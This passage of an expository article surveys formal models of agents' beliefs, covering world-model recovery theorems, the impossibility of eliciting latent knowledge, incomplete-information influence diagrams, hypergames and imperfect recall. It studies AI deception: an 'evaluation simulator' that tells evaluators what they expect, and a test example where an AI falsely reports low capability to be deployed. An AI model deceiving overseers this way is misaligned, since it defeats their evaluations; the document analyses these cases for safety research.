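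### Finding the switch points

Levine explains the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable, here the patient's strain, determines which one works. The figures here are illustrative, since he gives none. Drug B cures 60% of patients with strain 0 and nobody with strain 1. Drug A cures nobody with strain 0 and an unknown share $p$ of patients with strain 1. In a simulated clinic, an experimenter assigns each patient strain 1 with probability $\alpha$ and tells the agent the value of $\alpha$.

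Drug A then has an expected utility of $\alpha p$, and drug B has $0.6(1-\alpha)$. The agent prescribes B when $\alpha$ is small and A when it is large. If it switches at $\alpha=0.4$, the two drugs must be equally good there:

$$0.4\,p=0.6\times0.6,\qquad p=0.9$$

The experimenter has learned the cure rate that the agent acts on, without asking it anything.

An agent that took $p$ to be 0.45 would switch at 4/7 instead. If the true rate is 0.9, it would prescribe the wrong drug whenever $\alpha$ lay between 0.4 and 4/7, and at the top of that range it would lose about 26 cures per hundred patients. Low regret rules out such a large error. An agent whose regret never exceeds 0.015 must switch between 0.39 and 0.41, which puts the implied $p$ between 0.86 and 0.94. Doubling the allowed regret roughly doubles the possible error, as the theorem suggests.

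The same method recovers cause and effect. With probability $q$, the experimenter sends each patient to hospital and leaves the strain to take its course. Otherwise, the experimenter gives the patient strain 0. If a share $s$ of the people sent to hospital end up with strain 1, the overall probability of strain 1 is $qs$, and the agent should switch drugs when this equals 0.4. If it switches at $q=0.5$, then $s$ is 0.8. The experimenter then repeats the test but keeps patients out of hospital, and the agent switches at $q=0.8$, which makes the share 0.5. Being in hospital therefore raises the chance of strain 1. If the arrow ran from strain to hospital, the two switch points would have been the same.

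In a last test the experimenter leaves hospital stays alone as well, and the agent switches at $q=2/3$, so strain 1 has an overall probability of 0.6. Since $0.8h+0.5(1-h)=0.6$ gives $h=1/3$, a third of patients have been in hospital. The experimenter has now filled in the unknown parts of the model from four switch points, although the agent only chose between two drugs.

The full proof repeats this for each variable, working backwards from the utility. It mixes the intervention under study with one that fixes every variable, chosen so that the best decision changes. Let $\Delta$ be the advantage of one decision over the other under the first intervention and $\Delta'$ the same advantage under the second. The switch comes at

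$$q^*=\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{\Delta'}\Big)^{-1}$$

The experimenter can work out $\Delta'$ from the utility function, and can therefore calculate $\Delta$ after observing $q^*$. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, and measured how errors in the recovered model depended on regret.

### Many goals in one environment

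Real agents spend much of their time changing their environment, which the first theorem excludes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows it. The paper keeps the environment's dynamics fixed and varies the goal. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward, with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state. A goal is a state to reach or an action to take, at once, at the next step or eventually. Up to $n$ of these goals can be combined in a sequence, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

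The agent's policy then determines every transition probability $P$ in the environment, up to an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see how goals can reveal a probability, suppose a robot will push a sticky door a hundred times. Its first action commits it to one of two ways of satisfying its goal, either that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. If it chooses "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 69 and "at most $k$" from 70 onwards, it is acting as though the door opens about 70% of the time. More pushes would give a more precise estimate, which is why the bound shrinks as $n$ grows.

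Suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals up to 201 steps long. If an action has an even chance of producing some result, the bound on the error is about 0.07. For a result with a probability of 1%, the bound is about 0.014. This is larger than the probability, so the agent could be acting as though the result never happens, or as though it were more than twice as likely as it is. Even an agent that performs well over long tasks may therefore be wrong about rare consequences.

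How much an agent's policy reveals about its environment depends on the length of the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy places no useful bound on any transition probability. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length $n$, these agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

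An agent needs to know less to handle new goals than to handle new environments. If two variables change together at each step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. It needs to know which causes which only when something disrupts one of them. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove that restriction.

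Both theorems recover the true environment, because they assume the agent performs well in it. A variant in the 2025 paper comes closer to recovering the subjective model. Richens and colleagues replace the assumption of good performance with one of consistency, so that the agent has some world model $\mathcal M$ and its policy $\pi$ does nearly as well as possible according to $\mathcal M$:

$$P_{\mathcal M}(\text{goal achieved}\mid\pi)\ge(1-\delta)\max_{\pi'}P_{\mathcal M}(\text{goal achieved}\mid\pi')$$

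The same procedure then returns $\mathcal M$, whether or not it is accurate. Levine's pizza drone fails the original test because it delivers to the highway, but it could pass this one, and the procedure would return a model that includes its mistake about the address. This approach requires much less than Savage's theorem, which needs a complete ranking of the options and strong assumptions about rationality.

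Consistency is harder to check than performance because it refers to the model one is trying to find. Some choices would refute it. For example, no single model fits a robot that prefers "at most 60 openings" to "more than 60" but also prefers "more than 70" to "at most 70". However, an agent that passes every such check may still be relying on habits that happen to agree with one another. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the recovered model to plan or knows what the model contains.

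### When training covers only some of the shifts

Nobody can observe an agent under every shift. Suppose the experimenter in the clinic has only seen the agent prescribe B at $\alpha=0.3$ and A at $\alpha=0.5$. The switch point lies between these values, so the experimenter can predict that the agent will prescribe A at 0.6 but has no basis for a prediction at 0.4. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for agents in environments where nobody has observed them, assuming that a world model guides the agents' actions. No method of inference can produce tighter bounds from behaviour alone.

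A limited record of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its goal or its model of the world, which makes it harder to train a system to report what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Richens and Everitt, study this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it in 2021. "Latent" here describes facts that the questioners can't observe.

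Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from shifts to policies,

$$\Gamma:\mathbf I_{\mathcal M}\to\Pi_{\mathcal M}$$

where $\mathbf I_{\mathcal M}$ is the set of all shifts of the environment and $\Pi_{\mathcal M}$ the set of all policies in it. An agent is robustly capable if it gives an optimal policy for every shift. They also distinguish the true diagram $\mathcal M^*$ from the agent's own diagram $\mathcal M^A$. When someone asks about a variable $Y$, an answer is truthful if it gives the actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it has observed:

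$$y\in\arg\max_{\hat y}\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

An agent can be honest without being truthful. For example, a football referee who wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes may honestly overrule a correct call. But Friedl and colleagues use the Richens and Everitt theorem to prove that the most probable value in an agent's own model is also the true one if the agent's observations settle the answer with certainty in the true model and its regret is low enough. However, they restate the theorem as a claim about the agent's "subjective representation", whereas the original shows only that the policy contains the same information as a causal model. Their result therefore needs the further assumption that an agent believes what its policy implies.

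The main example is a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature against the report. Nobody measures sunshine, so the reward for answers about sunshine can depend only on the developers' best guess. Suppose they mark "sunny" as correct on every warm, dry day, and this rule happens to be right throughout training. Later, wildfire smoke drifts over the region, and the system learns of it.

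| | Warm, dry day in training | Warm, dry day with heavy smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Sunny | Not sunny |
| Developers' guess | Sunny | Sunny |
| Honest agent that understands smoke | Sunny | Not sunny |
| Agent that predicts the developers' guess | Sunny | Sunny |

Friedl and colleagues call the agent in the bottom row an evaluation simulator. It may understand smoke perfectly well. It earns exactly the same reward in training as the honest agent, because a utility function that rewards the best guess about the weather and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator favour the same policies there. The two functions favour different policies only under a shift that training never included. A training method that does not distinguish between agents with equally good behaviour in training may therefore produce either one. This result is the impossibility theorem, and its proof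 is short once the terms are defined. If the developers' rule already makes predictable mistakes in training, every agent that earns the maximum reward will be an evaluation simulator.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem that a capable agent's policies reveal its causal model, because Richens and Everitt assume that the theorist knows the utility function and that the agent performs well on it under every shift. Here the developers know neither what utility the agent acquired nor how it will behave outside training. The honest agent and the simulator can have the same causal model, correct in every detail, and differ only in what they want. The simulator needs a good model to predict the evaluator.

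The result is narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. The theorem rules out certainty for methods that select agents only by their behaviour. It does not establish how often such training would produce a simulator, which presumably depends on which of the two is easier for a network to learn. It also does not cover methods that look inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues hope others will use to provide feedback.

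### What the theorems take for granted

These results support the hope that capable agents will have largely accurate models. That support depends on the theorist first supplying the lists of variables and actions, the utility function, and an agent that responds properly to each shift.

A theorist can most easily misread an agent's beliefs by assuming the wrong utility function. Suppose the clinic's agent correctly believes that drug A cures 90% of patients with strain 1, but dislikes prescribing A by the equivalent of 0.1 of a cure. It switches at $\alpha=7/15$. A theorist who doesn't know about the dislike concludes that the agent believes the cure rate is 69%.

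The theorist can sometimes tell from the data that an assumption is wrong. Suppose an agent only half believes the announced $\alpha$ and acts on the midpoint between it and 0.5. If it knew the correct cure rate and disliked neither drug, it would switch at an announced value of 0.3. The theorist would then infer a cure rate of 140% and know that something was wrong. If the agent distrusted the announced value less, the theorist would infer a cure rate that was plausible but false. The Richens and Everitt proof also assumes that the theorist can query the policy exactly and without limit. Levine lists as an open problem how many observed actions the theorist would need without that access.

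Another difficulty is that both the theorems and the account of honesty express the agent's model in the theorist's variables, while a trained network may divide the world up differently. Richens and Everitt note that the shifts they consider do not include adding or removing variables, and Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's diagram contains the same variables as the true one. Levine cites work by Wentworth and Lorell on conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that predict equally well must translate into each other. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, go further and regard the search for a single true causal description as ill-posed.

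The list of actions matters most for an agent's beliefs about its own situation. In the shop, suppose a theorist lists only the large and small orders and varies the probability of high demand. The agent switches from small to large at 3/7, as it should, so its regret is zero and the recovered model of demand is perfect. But the test doesn't include asking the manager, so an agent that would never think of asking passes just as well as one that would.

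Adding "ask" to the list doesn't solve the problem. When high and low demand are equally likely, an agent that never asks does 20 worse than the best policy. Its regret is no longer low, so the theorem no longer guarantees an accurate model and cannot show why the agent never asks. Asking also changes what the agent knows when it orders, which violates the condition that decisions do not affect the environment. Friedl and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan partly relaxed this condition in 2025, but Richens and Everitt also exclude any shift that changes the decision itself, such as one that makes a new action available.

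The theorems therefore address at most two of the four questions about an agent's situation: what the world is like and, in the version with many goals, what would follow from each action. Both answers are limited to the variables and actions the theorist has specified. The theorems don't show what the agent thinks it can do, because they assume a given set of actions.

The theorems also don't show which decision the agent thinks it is facing. In the first theorem, there is only one decision, and the agent knows which shift applies. In the second, the agent sees the whole state, and its policy can depend on everything it has seen and done. A robot that lost count of how often the door had opened could not tell when to stop pushing, so it would fail many of the longer goals. The second theorem would then no longer apply to the robot, and we still wouldn't know how far it believed it had got.

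## Models that give the agent its own diagram of the situation

The theorems about robust agents derive an agent's model of the world from its choices. A theorist can also start with the agent's model and predict its choices, by drawing one diagram of the real situation and another of the situation the agent thinks it is in, then solving the agent's diagram. On this view, the standard formalism needs only one addition, a separate subjective model for each agent. The addition matters most when several agents interact, because each has to guess what the others believe and may guess wrongly.

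### An evaluation that the AI misunderstands

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, develop the view using the example of an AI system undergoing a test. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is an influence diagram with separate decision and utility nodes for each agent. The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI observes its capability and reports either "high" or "low", and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI's utility is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not.

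The human is testing the AI's honesty and can already see its capability. She gets 1 for deploying an AI that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that lied, and 0 for not deploying. But the AI believes she is testing for dangerous capabilities. Its diagram has no arrow from its capability to her decision, so in the diagram she can learn about the capability only from the report. The diagram also gives her different payoffs, with 1 for deploying a system with low capability and −5 for deploying one with high capability.

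In the AI's diagram, it makes sense for the human to deploy when she hears "low". The AI therefore always reports "low" and expects a payoff of 1. The real human deploys only when the report is true, so she catches the lie whenever the capability is high. The AI's actual expected payoff is

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$$

Truthful reporting would have earned the AI 1, but the AI expects it to earn only 0.8 because it thinks that truthfully reporting "high" would stop the human from deploying it.

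| The AI's policy | Expected payoff in its own diagram | Expected payoff in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Always report "low" | 1 | 0.8 |
| Report truthfully | 0.8 | 1 |

The AI is wrong about both what the human can see and what she wants, and correcting only one mistake would give it no reason to be honest. If it learned only that she can see its capability, it would expect her to deploy it when its capability is low and refuse when it is high, whatever it reported. If it learned only that she cares about honesty, it would still think she couldn't detect a lie. An operator who corrected one mistake and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the AI simply likes to deceive.

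### Beliefs about beliefs

Foxabbott and colleagues define an incomplete-information MAID as

$$\mathcal I=(N,S^*,\mathbf S),\qquad S=\big(\mathcal M^{S},(P_i^{S})_{i\in N}\big)\ \text{ for each } S\in\mathbf S$$

Here $N$ is the set of agents, $\mathbf S$ is a set of subjective models, and $S^*$ is the true one. Each model $S$ contains a diagram $\mathcal M^S$ and, for every agent $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ over $\mathbf S$. $P_i^S(S')$ is the probability agent $i$ gives to $S'$ when $S$ is true. Since each model includes the beliefs of all the agents, an agent that is unsure which model is true can be unsure about other agents' beliefs as well as about the world. Beliefs about beliefs are called higher-order beliefs.

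The distributions must also satisfy a coherence condition:

$$P_i^S\big(\{S'\in\mathbf S : P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\big)=1$$

In words, an agent assigns zero probability to any situation in which its beliefs would differ from its actual ones. It therefore knows its own beliefs, though it can be mistaken about everything else. This is a strong assumption about a trained network, whose beliefs about itself came from training like its other beliefs.

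The evaluation needs only two diagrams, $S^H$ and $S^A$. $S^H$ is the true one and contains the honesty test. In it, the human is certain of $S^H$ and the AI is certain of $S^A$. $S^A$ contains the capability test, and in it both are certain of $S^A$. To find out what the AI thinks the human thinks the AI thinks, we start at $S^H$ and follow the AI's belief to $S^A$, where every further step stays. Two diagrams therefore describe an endless hierarchy of beliefs. The AI takes it to be common knowledge that this is a capability test, and the human knows that the AI thinks so.

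### Predicting what the agents will do

Game theorists could already represent players with conflicting beliefs using extensive-form games, which are decision trees with several players. In these trees, an information set groups the positions that a player can't tell apart. Foxabbott and colleagues adapt a version from a textbook by Michael Maschler, Eilon Solan and Shmuel Zamir, and prove that their adaptation is equivalent to the original. One can convert a set of diagrams into such a game, or the reverse, without changing the utility that each agent expects from each combination of policies. The diagrams are more compact and show cause and effect, but they don't represent any situations that the trees can't.

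The equivalence also guarantees a Nash equilibrium if the game is finite and the agents never forget anything. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better, according to its own beliefs, by changing only its own policy. Nash equilibrium is a poor guide when agents hold conflicting beliefs. The human's policy has to specify what she would do in the capability test as well as in the honesty test. She is certain that she is running the honesty test, so planning to flip a coin in the capability test doesn't lower her expected payoff. The AI is certain that it faces the capability test, so it responds to the coin flip and expects a payoff of 0 whatever it reports. Always reporting "low" is a best response, but so is telling the truth, and the AI's policy can be either in a Nash equilibrium.

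The coin flip also makes no sense from the AI's point of view. If the AI always reports "low", a human who believed this was a capability test would gain $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-5)=0.4$ on average by deploying it. The AI should expect her to do that. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose a different solution for agents whose hierarchy of beliefs stops at some finite depth. The theorist fixes a policy at the bottom of the hierarchy and works upwards, giving each agent its best response to the policies below:

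1. The AI believes that the human expects truthful reports. This is the assumption at the bottom.
2. In the AI's diagram, the human's best response is to deploy only if the report is "low".
3. The AI's best response to that is to report "low" every time.
4. The real human, who sees the AI's capability, deploys it only if the report is true.

This recursive best response produces the lie and the payoff of 0.8. Its result also depends on the starting assumption and the number of steps, at least for other numbers. If the capability were high with probability 0.3, the four steps would come out as before. But if the AI believed that the human expected it to report "low" every time, it would realise that she would lose 0.8 on average by deploying on such a report, and it would expect her to refuse. A prediction about whether the AI lies can therefore depend on how many layers of belief the theorist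 gives it, which is difficult to find out for any real system.

### Harsanyi's types and the common prior

In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed what is now the usual way to model players who don't know which game they are playing. Each player has a type, a hidden variable that represents its private information, including its preferences. All the players know the common prior, a probability distribution over combinations of types. Each player learns its own type and uses Bayes's rule to work out how likely the others' possible types are. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that Harsanyi turned ignorance about the game into ignorance about a state variable, just as Bayesian reinforcement learning does with ignorance about the environment. The shop agent's uncertainty about whether its manager was informed or guessing was a simple case of this. When there are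 several agents, an agent may also want to hide its type.

The textbook form is more restrictive than the evaluation example requires. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Bayesian Games*, assume that all the possible games have the same players and the same strategies and differ only in payoffs. The common prior is a further restriction, since it allows players to disagree only if they have seen different information. No useful common prior $p$ exists for the evaluation. The AI is certain of $S^A$ in both situations, so averaging its beliefs over the prior must give

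$$p(S^A)=1\times p(S^H)+1\times p(S^A)$$

and hence $p(S^H)=0$. The human is nevertheless certain of $S^H$, and she couldn't have reached that belief by updating from zero.

The theorist can get around this, but the model then no longer describes the AI's mistaken belief. Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, mention a result by the economist Roger Myerson that one can convert any finite game with conflicting beliefs into one with a common prior by changing the utilities. In the evaluation, the theorist could give $S^H$ and $S^A$ a prior probability of 1/2 each, double the AI's payoffs in $S^A$, and set them to zero in $S^H$. The AI would expect the same utility from each policy as before, and would make the same choices. But the model would now describe an AI that thinks there is a 1/2 chance it is facing an honesty test and doesn't care what happens if it is. A developer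 would want to fix that AI differently from one that has misunderstood the test.

Beliefs and attitudes to risk can similarly substitute for each other. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) illustrates how risk-averse players can be equivalent to risk-neutral players whose beliefs could not come from a common prior.

Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial even in economics, where it is ordinarily used. It seems much less plausible for a person and a neural network, because they do not start with the same beliefs and then see different data.

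### Older models with more than one picture

Researchers were giving each agent its own model of the situation long before 2025. In *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) trace one tradition, hypergame theory, to Peter Bennett's 1977 work. A hypergame gives each player its own version of the game, and these versions may differ in their players, actions or preferences. One of the survey's examples is rock-paper-scissors with a player who doesn't recognise scissors as a possible move. Under the usual rules, that player will always choose paper, which beats rock and ties with itself. If the opponent knows this, it can play scissors and win every round.

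One formal version of hypergames distinguishes the actions available to a player from the actions the player considers, as the shop agent example requires. It is less useful for predicting what players will do, because a hypergame Nash equilibrium must be an ordinary equilibrium in each player's own game. Foxabbott and colleagues note that the behavior in the evaluation, where the AI always reports "low" and the human deploys only when the report is true, is not an equilibrium in either diagram. The survey covers 49 studies in areas such as cybersecurity and robotics, and finds that practical applications often rely on simplified versions of the theory.

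*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes how to predict another agent's decision by drawing an influence diagram for that agent and solving it. Gal and Pfeffer extended this approach by connecting many such diagrams in a network. Each diagram, or "block", is a mental model that some agent might use. A Mod node in a block gives the probability that an agent is using a particular block to make a particular decision. The arrows between blocks can form a loop, which represents two agents reasoning about each other's reasoning.

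An agent can also be uncertain about how it will make its own decisions. Gal and Pfeffer describe executives who know that advertising will make them overconfident about sales and may lead them to produce too much. If the likely losses are large enough, they should not advertise. To represent this, Gal and Pfeffer distinguish an agent's best response from the strategy it will actually play, a distinction that the recursive solution doesn't make.

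Gal and Pfeffer also tested the approach on repeated rock-paper-scissors. Their program kept several models of its opponent, in which the opponent followed a predictable pattern or tried to outguess a player who had noticed the pattern. It beat all of the top ten programs from an earlier competition. The comparison somewhat favoured it, though, because they stopped the competition winner from reverting to random play when it was losing, and limited the opponents' memory to 100 rounds.

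Foxabbott and colleagues say that networks of influence diagrams assume a common prior, an assumption their own framework drops. Gal and Pfeffer, however, say that it is natural to relax this assumption within their networks, and give an example in which two baseball managers disagree about how fast a runner is. The two frameworks are therefore closer than Foxabbott and colleagues suggest. Gal and Pfeffer's objection to Harsanyi's types also supports both frameworks. They object that a type combines what an agent knows about the world with how it thinks the world works, and that a reader of the resulting game can't tell whether two types act differently because of their beliefs or their preferences.

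### The agent's model as a variable

An incomplete-information MAID attaches an agent's beliefs to a diagram but doesn't include them as a node, so the diagram doesn't show what caused them. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes them a node by adding a variable $M$ for the agent's subjective model, along with a variable $D$ for the decision theory it follows. He observes that decision theorists often call an agent's probabilities subjective but use the same symbol for them as for objective ones.

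His main example is the smoking lesion problem. Some people have a genetic lesion that makes them more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer, so smoking and cancer would be correlated even if smoking were harmless. Sjölander gives each variable an equation that lists its direct causes. With $G$ for the lesion and $A$ for the act of smoking, the equations for the act and for the agent's model are

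$$A:=f_A(D,M,G,\varepsilon_A),\qquad M:=f_M(D,\varepsilon_M)$$

where each $\varepsilon$ stands for all other influences on that variable. The model depends on $D$ because the theory an agent follows may affect which parts of its model it thinks through carefully. Cancer depends on the lesion and on smoking, and the utility $U$ depends on smoking and on cancer. Each of these dependences is an arrow in the diagram, and no arrow runs from the lesion to $M$.

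If $M$ has the value $m$, an agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act that would produce the most utility according to $m$:

$$A:=\arg\max_a E(U(a);m)$$

An agent that follows evidential decision theory instead judges each act by how well off the people who perform it tend to be, so it maximises $E(U\mid A=a;m)$. To see how $D$ and $M$ work together, suppose smoking adds 10 to everyone's utility, cancer subtracts 100, and smoking does not cause cancer. Because of the lesion, 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer.

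| Decision theory $D$ | Subjective model $M$ | Estimated gain from smoking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The lesion explains the difference in cancer rates | 10 | Smokes |
| Causal | Smoking explains the difference | 10 − 20 = −10 | Doesn't smoke |
| Evidential | 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer | 10 − 20 = −10 | Doesn't smoke |

Both agents that abstain miss the best result, but for different reasons. The first is mistaken about what causes cancer, and correcting its model would change its choice. The second has the statistics right but uses them in a way that causal decision theorists reject, so telling it that smoking is harmless might not change its choice. Without $M$ and $D$, the diagram would not distinguish between the two agents, since neither smokes.

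Sjölander's theorems use $M$ less than this example suggests. He compares decision theories by how well people would do on average if everyone adopted the same one. He proves that, by this measure, causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory, and that a theory on which each agent maximises its own expected utility, rather than the population's average, does best. Both results assume that the choice of theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to, and that each agent's model is correct about the quantities the agent uses. The theorems therefore don't cover an agent with a mistaken model, which is the case that matters most here. They also cover only a single choice by agents that act independently. Sjölander leaves repeated choices and interactions between agents to future work.

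### Where the agent's diagram comes from

Foxabbott and colleagues can predict the AI's lie because they wrote its misunderstanding into the model. An evaluator who didn't suspect the misunderstanding would put only the honesty test in $\mathbf S$ and predict truthful reports. The framework allows an agent to be wrong only in ways that the theorist has thought of and listed.

As with the shop agent, the behaviour fits more than one explanation. An AI that always reports "low" may have misunderstood the test, or it may understand the test perfectly but dislike reporting "high" so much that this outweighs the 2 it would gain from deployment. If an operator explained both what the human sees and what she wants, only the AI that had misunderstood would start to tell the truth.

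A more technical problem arises when the agent's own diagram omits an available action. In this framework, an agent observes its set of available actions when it reaches a decision. Suppose the real shop diagram has the actions "large order", "small order" and "ask", but the agent's own diagram has only the two orders. At the real decision, the agent observes a set of three actions that appears nowhere in its diagram. Its policy must still specify an action for that decision. But the agent assigns the decision zero probability, so its expected utility is the same whichever action the policy specifies, and it has no reason to prefer the large order to asking.

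The recursive solution excludes such an agent because it assumes that agents give some probability to every decision they could actually encounter, which Foxabbott and colleagues call open-mindedness. The theorist could instead solve the agent's two-option diagram separately and assume that the agent follows that solution. This gives the right answer and is roughly how hypergames work, but it adds a rule that the framework doesn't contain. Games with unawareness are designed for agents of this kind.

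None of these models predicts which diagram training will produce. Foxabbott and colleagues mention this as a basic problem for building safe agents and point to a theorem by Richens and Everitt that gives part of an answer. If the AI had trained on the honesty test, it would have lost its deployment about one time in ten and would probably have learned to report truthfully. But if it first encounters the test after training, its diagram will depend on how it generalises from other situations, and no low-regret theorem applies. In Sjölander's notation, the effect of training belongs in the function $f_M$. He also allows other variables to influence $M$, so one could add an arrow from the training environment, but $f_M$ would remain unspecified.

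The recursive solution and the proof that an equilibrium exists also require perfect recall, meaning that at each decision the agent remembers everything it has observed and done. An agent in this framework can be unsure which diagram is true, but it cannot forget that it took the same test an hour ago.

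## Models of an agent that cannot tell which of its choices it is facing

Trained systems often lack perfect recall. An operator can run one program many times, sometimes all at once, and a run may keep no memory of the others. For example, the shop agent that keeps no record of its replies can't tell from a repeated request whether an order is already on its way.

Most formal models of agents assume perfect recall, but *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to drop this assumption for software, even though computers have plenty of reliable memory. Designers may want an agent to forget private data. Parts of a distributed system may have to act before they can exchange information. Different users may run copies of the same program, none of which knows what the others have seen. This kind of forgetting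 is also easier to model than human forgetting because the designer knows what the system keeps. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions research on delegating decisions to an AI agent that forgets, so that people can show it ideas they would not want anyone to keep.

### Forgetting and missing information

The usual definition comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A history $h$ is the sequence of moves so far, by the agent and by chance. Its experience, $\exp(h)$, lists the information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it took there. An agent has perfect recall if

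$$\exp(h)=\exp(h')\quad\text{whenever } h \text{ and } h' \text{ are in the same information set}$$

Perfect recall requires that if an agent can't tell two positions apart, it must have seen and done the same things on the way to both. An agent that doesn't know next week's demand can meet this condition, because it never had the information. An agent with imperfect recall lacks something that it, or an earlier run, once knew. This can happen without memory loss. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who can picture every intersection he has passed but can't work out that he is at the 17th. A language model with a very long log in its context could have the same trouble.

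Forgetting can give an agent a reason to abandon its own plan. Suppose one run of the shop agent learns whether demand is high or low. It can order at once, which earns 20 if demand is high and nothing if it is low, or leave the order to a later run that doesn't know the demand. A large order by the later run earns 30 if demand is high and loses 40 if it is low, while a small order earns nothing if demand is high and 20 if it is low. The best plan is to order at once when demand is high and otherwise have the later run place a small order, so that the agent earns 20 in both cases. But a run that sees high demand would rather have the later run place a large order, for 30. It can't arrange this, because the later run would then place a large order when demand was low too. Piccione and Rubinstein have an example with the same structure. A note to the later run would solve the problem, but they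 exclude such aids.

An agent is called absent-minded if it can pass through the same information set (a set of decision points it cannot tell apart) twice in one history. Such an agent can do strictly better by randomising than by following any fixed rule. Suppose a shop sends the agent two identical requests, each handled in a separate run, and exactly one order has any value to the shop. If both runs follow the same fixed rule, they always produce two orders or none. If each run flips a coin, the shop gets exactly one order half the time.

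An agent that lacks only ordinary information never needs to randomize. If it passes through each information set at most once, its expected payoff is linear in the probability it gives to each action there. A linear function is highest at an endpoint, so some fixed action does at least as well as any mixture. An absent-minded agent can pass through the same information set more than once, using the same probability each time. Its expected payoff can then include squares and higher powers of that probability, so randomizing can do better than any fixed action.

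### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he never does. If he continues with probability $c$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

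$$V(c)=4c(1-c)+c^2=4c-3c^2$$

This is highest at $c=2/3$, where it equals 4/3.

Now he comes to an exit and reconsiders. Under his plan he is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second. Over many trips, three out of every five exits he came to would be first exits, so he believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first. If he continues with some new probability $p$ from here on, he expects

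$$\tfrac35\,(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25\,\big(4(1-p)+p\big)$$

The best value of $p$ is 1/3, which gives him 9/5, whereas keeping to 2/3 gives 8/5. He therefore wants to halve his chance of continuing, although he has learned nothing new, since he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit. If he used 1/3 at both exits, he would average $V(1/3)=1$, less than under his original plan.

Reconsidering again doesn't bring the driver back to 2/3. If he continues with probability 1/3, he should be 3/4 sure that he is at the first exit, and continuing with probability 1/2 then looks best. The only plan he would not change on reconsidering is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19.

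### What the driver controls

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that the driver reasons differently in the bar and on the road, but deny that this creates a paradox. In their response to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explain the argument that the driver controls only his present action and must take the rest of his behaviour as fixed. If this is the first exit, he will decide again at the second without remembering what he did here. He should therefore assume that he will continue there with probability 2/3, whatever he does now.

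| Present choice | If this is the first exit (3/5) | If this is the second exit (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Exiting and continuing are worth the same to him, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. This is true of no other plan. If his plan is to continue with probability $c$, exiting now is worth $4c/(1+c)$ and continuing is worth $(4-2c)/(1+c)$, and these are equal only at $c=2/3$. At any higher $c$ he would do better to exit, and at any lower $c$ he would do better to continue.

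Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test, but they don't consider the argument conclusive. The argument assumes that the driver can change what he does at one exit without changing what he does at the other. This seems doubtful for two runs of one program with identical input, because reasoning that leads the first run to depart from its policy will probably lead the second to do the same.

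An evidential decision theorist would therefore treat the present choice as evidence about the other runs. Tewolde and colleagues explain how this reasoning can also support the best plan. If the driver assumes that a new probability $p$ applies at every exit, including past ones, he should use $p$ to calculate the chance of each complete trip. His expected payoff is then $V(p)$, which is again highest at $p = 2/3$. The driver who arrived at 1/3 applied his new probability from the current exit onward but used the old one to judge where he was.

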